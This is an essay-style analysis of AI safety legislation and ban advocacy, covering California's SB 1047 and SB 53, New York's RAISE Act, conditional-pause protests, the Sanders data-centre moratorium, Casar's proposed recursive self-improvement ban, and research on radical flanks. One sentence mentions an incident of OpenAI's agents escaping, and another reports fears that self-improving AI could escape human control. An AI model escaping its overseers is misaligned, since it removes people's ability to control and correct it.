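California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt in the United States to regulate frontier models by law. The version a state Assembly committee proposed in 2024 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from using or releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an independent auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a later version that September.

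In *In Support of SB 1047*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that anyone serious about a problem can't reject an available, useful step because they would prefer an unavailable, utopian solution. But he granted that people who fear a sudden explosion in AI abilities might see the bill as tissue paper in front of an approaching tank. He thought the bill would help most if the dangers grew gradually, giving governments time to respond to each one. Two people equally afraid of superintelligence could therefore disagree about SB 1047 because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

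Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), large developers must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks and the results of their risk assessments, report major incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. They must also keep their published commitments, but nobody independent has to check what they report, and the state gets no emergency powers. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

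The Future of Life Institute backed SB 53 with reservations. Speaking for the institute in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) called the bill vital and a landmark but said more work remained. A 2025 California Assembly analysis lists the institute among the bill's registered supporters, along with the Existential Risk Observatory, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic. People who wanted to halt or slow AI development could support the same law as a frontier AI company because it required transparency and did not address superintelligence.

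MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI registered neither support nor opposition in the committee lists for SB 1047 and SB 53, but this is poor evidence of what they thought of the bills. The Future of Life Institute is also missing from the SB 1047 list, yet it publicly urged Newsom to sign that bill. Registering a position also takes staff time in Sacramento, which a small or foreign group may prefer to use elsewhere. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI all want rules far stricter than either bill. PauseAI, for example, wants developers to need permission before they start training, which neither bill required.

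New York's RAISE Act was weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with one almost identical to California's SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. In the compromise that followed, industry lobbyists got a law closer to California's, and the sponsors got stronger rules on reporting safety incidents, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

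The laws have become somewhat stronger since then. In 2026 Illinois passed the first law requiring outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. That requirement had been one of the main provisions of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Also in 2026, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked companies to agree on a verified limit to their pace. One modest law may have led to the next, but OpenAI's escaped agents had also alarmed legislators in between, and they might have acted after that incident even if SB 53 had never passed.

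### Hunger strikes and a conditional pledge

The two hunger strikers of September 2025 made different demands. Reichstadter, outside Anthropic, called on the company to stop at once, whatever its rivals did. Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind, asked for less. Stop The AI Race, the group he organises, says the protest's main demand was a public commitment to pause if every other company did the same. In January 2026 DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos that he would be open to such a pause. He may have had reasons other than the protest for saying so, and DeepMind kept training models.

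On 21 March 2026 Trazzi's group marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Stop The AI Race (2026) asked each company's chief executive to commit to stop developing frontier models if every other laboratory in the world credibly did so, with independent auditors checking. Existing models could stay in use. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported that dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic. Trazzi told her he thought the conditional pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to it.

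The demand fits the prisoner's dilemma that companies say they face. A chief executive who makes the pledge gives up nothing until all the others have made it too, so fear of falling behind is no excuse for refusing. Refusal would suggest that a company wants to race even if it could safely stop. But the pledge achieves little by itself, because no laboratory has to pause if even one anywhere refuses. The group also didn't say how long the pause should last or what conditions would end it.

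By the group's next large march, in July, the wording had changed to every other "major" laboratory. This removes small companies' veto, but each Chinese company at the frontier still has one. One marcher, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026), wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined because the demand, which allowed existing AI to continue, was so specific, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

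The group asked for more after Amodei and Altman called on governments to manage the pace of AI development. According to Trazzi, it planned to march to San Francisco's City Hall and ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. That demand fits badly with the group's statement in March that slowing down required coordination and not unilateral action. A pause in San Francisco would bind a few companies and leave DeepMind and every Chinese laboratory free to continue. The city also has no obvious authority over the data centres in Tennessee or Georgia where models are trained. The march could still put pressure on the federal government, which had yet to answer the two executives.

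### Sanders's moratorium on data centres

Sanders proposed a partial measure of his own before he proposed a ban. On 25 March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States. It covers any site used to develop or run AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that

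- require federal approval of AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten the future of humanity;
- share the economic gains of AI with workers and prevent it from displacing them;
- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, give local communities a veto, and require union jobs;
- expressly end the moratorium.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which at first would mean practically every country.

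*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to slow AI development and give democracy a chance to catch up. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and training methods have improved about threefold, for a combined gain of about fifteenfold. If a moratorium stopped the growth in computation and methods kept improving at the same rate, a rough calculation suggests that a gain that now takes one year would take about two and a half. In practice the slowdown would be smaller at first, because companies could move existing chips from serving customers to training.

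The bill's conditions for lifting its restrictions have little to do with superintelligence. A government that kept electricity bills down could meet many of them without making any progress on alignment, but it could not do so if AI had eliminated jobs, even if it had solved alignment. The bill's approval rule also applies only to products that a company releases. Sanders and Casar's September bill closed that gap by covering internal use.

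The moratorium on data center construction has won support that a ban on superintelligence has not. When the environmental group Food & Water Watch first called for one in October 2025, most people dismissed the idea, its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sanders recalled in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a February statement, that people had considered his proposal radical and fringe a few months before. He also welcomed a moratorium in Denver. By the time he introduced the bill, more than 100 communities had passed local moratoria and 12 states were considering their own.

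Many of these supporters are worried about electricity prices, water and land. They may lose interest if companies pay for their own power stations, and a town that blocks a data centre may be content to see it built in the next county. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections had embraced data-centre pauses more quickly than Democrats considering a run for president. The moratorium is a useful first step for Sanders because it is popular with voters, but its popularity doesn't show that they would support the second step.

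### Casar's "skinny bill"

In November 2026 Casar suggested a smaller version of the bill he had introduced with Sanders two months earlier. The day after METR published its finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, quoted by Reason, he said that until the situation was better controlled, Congress could not allow recursive self-improvement to continue unabated. He thought a "skinny bill" against it should be an important priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans.

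A skinny bill would forbid much less than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which also covers deception, hacking and help with weapons. Casar's wording is also softer because it includes a vague condition for lifting the ban, "until we have better control", whereas the Act's ban is permanent. He may have been speaking loosely in an interview, and he had not withdrawn the larger bill.

Casar hasn't said exactly what he would prohibit. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. The skinny bill would need a definition even more than the Act, because the ban would be its only provision. A definition that covered all use of AI in AI research would forbid tools that nearly every software engineer now uses, while one that covered only research without any human involvement would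 let a company comply by paying someone to approve each step.

Amodei's waiting period targets the same process, so the two men could negotiate a compromise. A law could forbid companies to use a much more capable model for AI research until an agency approved it, instead of letting them proceed automatically after 60 to 90 days. This would give Casar a prohibition and Amodei a way for companies to proceed. Ban advocates who expect recursive self-improvement to be the last step before superintelligence would get most of the protection they want, if the agency was hard to persuade.

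### Answers to the companies' own plans

People who want a long halt have generally welcomed the companies' calls to slow down and then asked for more. Amodei's November plan included a power to block models, which Lifland backed, but he wanted a far longer slowdown, while Häggström wanted a full stop. When world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination in September, the Future of Life Institute welcomed this but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

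On 18 November 2026, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Anthropic sold shares to the public the day after the statement appeared, raising more than $81 billion. Its November plan for a law came twelve days after the statement, so the statement was not a response to that plan.

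The signatories include Soares of MIRI, Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Gary Marcus. They also include Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who argues for building AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. They could all sign because the statement asks for no ban, pause or law, so their signatures are not evidence of support for a halt. The statement does show that some leading ban advocates object to a company using the language of safety to gain trust, money and influence over legislation. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety calls this a disconnect between the company's safety branding and its conduct.

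People who raise that objection can still support laws that Anthropic likes. Tegmark's institute supported SB 53 alongside the company, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Praising Anthropic's voluntary promises would give it credit for commitments it can drop, but a law binds the company whatever its motives.

### Whether small steps help or hinder a ban

Supporters of partial measures expect them to build institutions that a later ban could use. The state laws have done this only to a limited extent. California now receives reports about the risks of models that companies use internally, which could provide early warning, but it can't order a company to stop. Industry fought hardest against the provisions that would have been most useful to a ban, such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement and New York's bar on dangerous releases. A chip register or an inspectorate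 would contribute much more, but no state has created either.

A second benefit of partial measures is extra time. Those months matter more to people who think researchers are close to solving alignment than to people who expect the work to take decades. Even for the second group, an extra year might be long enough for governments to negotiate a treaty. But the time is wasted if everyone treats the partial measure as enough.

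Partial measures can also widen support, as Sloan's account and the spread of data-centre moratoria suggest. But the new supporters have agreed only to the small step, and some may oppose the larger one. For example, a union that wants its members to build data centres could be an ally only until Sanders's conditions were met.

The main argument against partial measures is that they make a dangerous activity look responsible. If the government licenses a frontier model, the public may assume that someone has shown it is safe, much as diners trust a restaurant with an inspection certificate. Disclosure laws carry less of this risk because they don't declare anything safe. The risk is greater with a charter like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, even though the bill's sponsors want a permanent ban.

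Opponents also fear that legislators who have just passed a modest AI law may feel they have dealt with the subject and move on. The legislators who wrote the California and New York laws did not move on, and went on to ask for limits on the pace of development. But they were the ones who cared most about the issue, and their colleagues may have been satisfied with SB 53. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would be a more serious danger, because Congress might then be reluctant to return to the subject.

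Finally, partial measures leave the danger in place. Under SB 53, for example, a company could build superintelligence as long as it published its plans. Whether that is a reason to oppose the law depends on whether it displaces a stronger one. Ban advocates lose little by supporting a weak law that doesn't, but if legislators are choosing between a ban and a milder law, supporting the milder one may keep the ban from passing. No legislature has yet come close enough to passing a ban to face that choice.

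### What research on radical flanks found

Sociologists use the term "radical flank" for a group whose demands or methods are more extreme than those of the rest of its movement. Such a group might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole movement. If the first effect is stronger, ban advocates may help pass milder laws, even ones they refuse to endorse.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in all. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The experiments varied whether the second group used radical methods, such as destroying property, and whether it had a radical agenda. Participants supported the moderate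 group more when the second group's methods were radical, because the moderates then seemed less extreme. A radical agenda without radical methods did not have this effect.

In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. They used surveys of 1,415 people in Britain from before and after a week in November 2022 when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway that circles London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of the moderate group. The rise was small, and other news that week may have contributed to it, since the study had no comparison group that was unaware of the protest.

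Violence can do a cause much more harm. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protests in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, he compared places where rain had kept people indoors with places where it had not. The violence shifted white voters towards the Republicans by an estimated 1.5–7.9%. Wasow measured the effect on a whole cause, not on a moderate group within it, which may be why his result is the opposite of what the experiments found.

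These results are less encouraging for Yudkowsky's supporters than they might hope. His agenda is radical, but he campaigns with articles and books, and in the experiments a radical agenda alone didn't help moderates. StopAI's blockades are closer to the methods that did help, though far milder than destroying property. A radical flank can also affect only people who have heard of it. One local outlet came to StopAI's press conference before its trial, whereas the motorway protests were national news for days.

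The public must also be able to tell the groups apart. The experiments described two separate organisations, which made them easy to distinguish. Few people know the difference between PauseAI and StopAI. The man accused of firebombing Altman's home had posted on PauseAI's server, although he was not a member. An attack like that could easily harm both groups.

Ban advocates might not welcome even a clear benefit to moderates. StopAI's protests could help PauseAI, but they could equally help Amodei, whose speed limit looks mild beside a permanent ban. Ban advocates would count that as a success if they think a speed limit makes a later halt easier, but as a failure if they think it makes the race respectable. None of these studies measured whether passing a moderate law helps or hurts a movement's more radical demands.

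### Timing, scope and the end goal

Ban advocates can compromise on when a halt begins, by accepting smaller steps first or waiting for others to join. They can compromise on its scope by accepting that some AI development stays legal. They can also compromise on its ultimate goal, by accepting that companies may build superintelligence before the advocates' own conditions are met, or by dropping a demand that companies never build it.

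| Group | Timing | Scope | End goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Would accept stages before a full agreement, but wants governments to act now | Existing models and some specialised AI may continue | No compromise; superintelligence must wait for far better alignment |
| PauseAI | Wants a pause soon | Exempts narrow AI and smaller models | Mostly firm, though its 2026 charter would end the pause once binding standards exist |
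| StopAI | Would phase out larger networks gradually, but quickly | Recent statements sometimes omit AGI | No compromise; the ban is permanent |
| Future of Life Institute | Supports disclosure laws in the meantime | Would ban only superintelligence | Firm on its two conditions |
| ControlAI | Asks British legislators for binding regulation first | Would license powerful AI outside its bans | Wants at least 20 years without superintelligence |
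| Sanders and Casar | Sanders proposed a data-centre moratorium first | Casar would accept a bill on recursive self-improvement alone | Permanent in the Act; Casar's recent wording is conditional |
| Stop The AI Race | Would let each company wait until the others agree | Covers only frontier development | Takes no position on a permanent ban |

The groups compromise most readily on which AI systems a ban would cover, partly because many of them never wanted to stop all AI. They would rather exempt drug-discovery programs and existing chatbots than lose a treaty over them. The exception is StopAI's original proposal, which called for destroying every model at GPT-4's level.

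Compromises on timing are harder to judge because they depend on how much time is left. Supporting a chip register this year and a halt later works for MIRI only if superintelligence doesn't arrive first. The faster AI progresses, the larger a concession it is to wait. Stop The AI Race has made the most open-ended concession on timing, since its pause would never start if one major company refused.

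Almost no ban advocates have given up the goal of a ban. PauseAI's charter comes closest to doing so, though it may only be loosely worded. A group that accepted binding standards in place of a solution to alignment would in effect share the position of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who wants companies to build powerful AI under strict rules. Advocates who still want a ban can therefore support SB 53 and march for a conditional pledge while refusing to call Anthropic a safe company.
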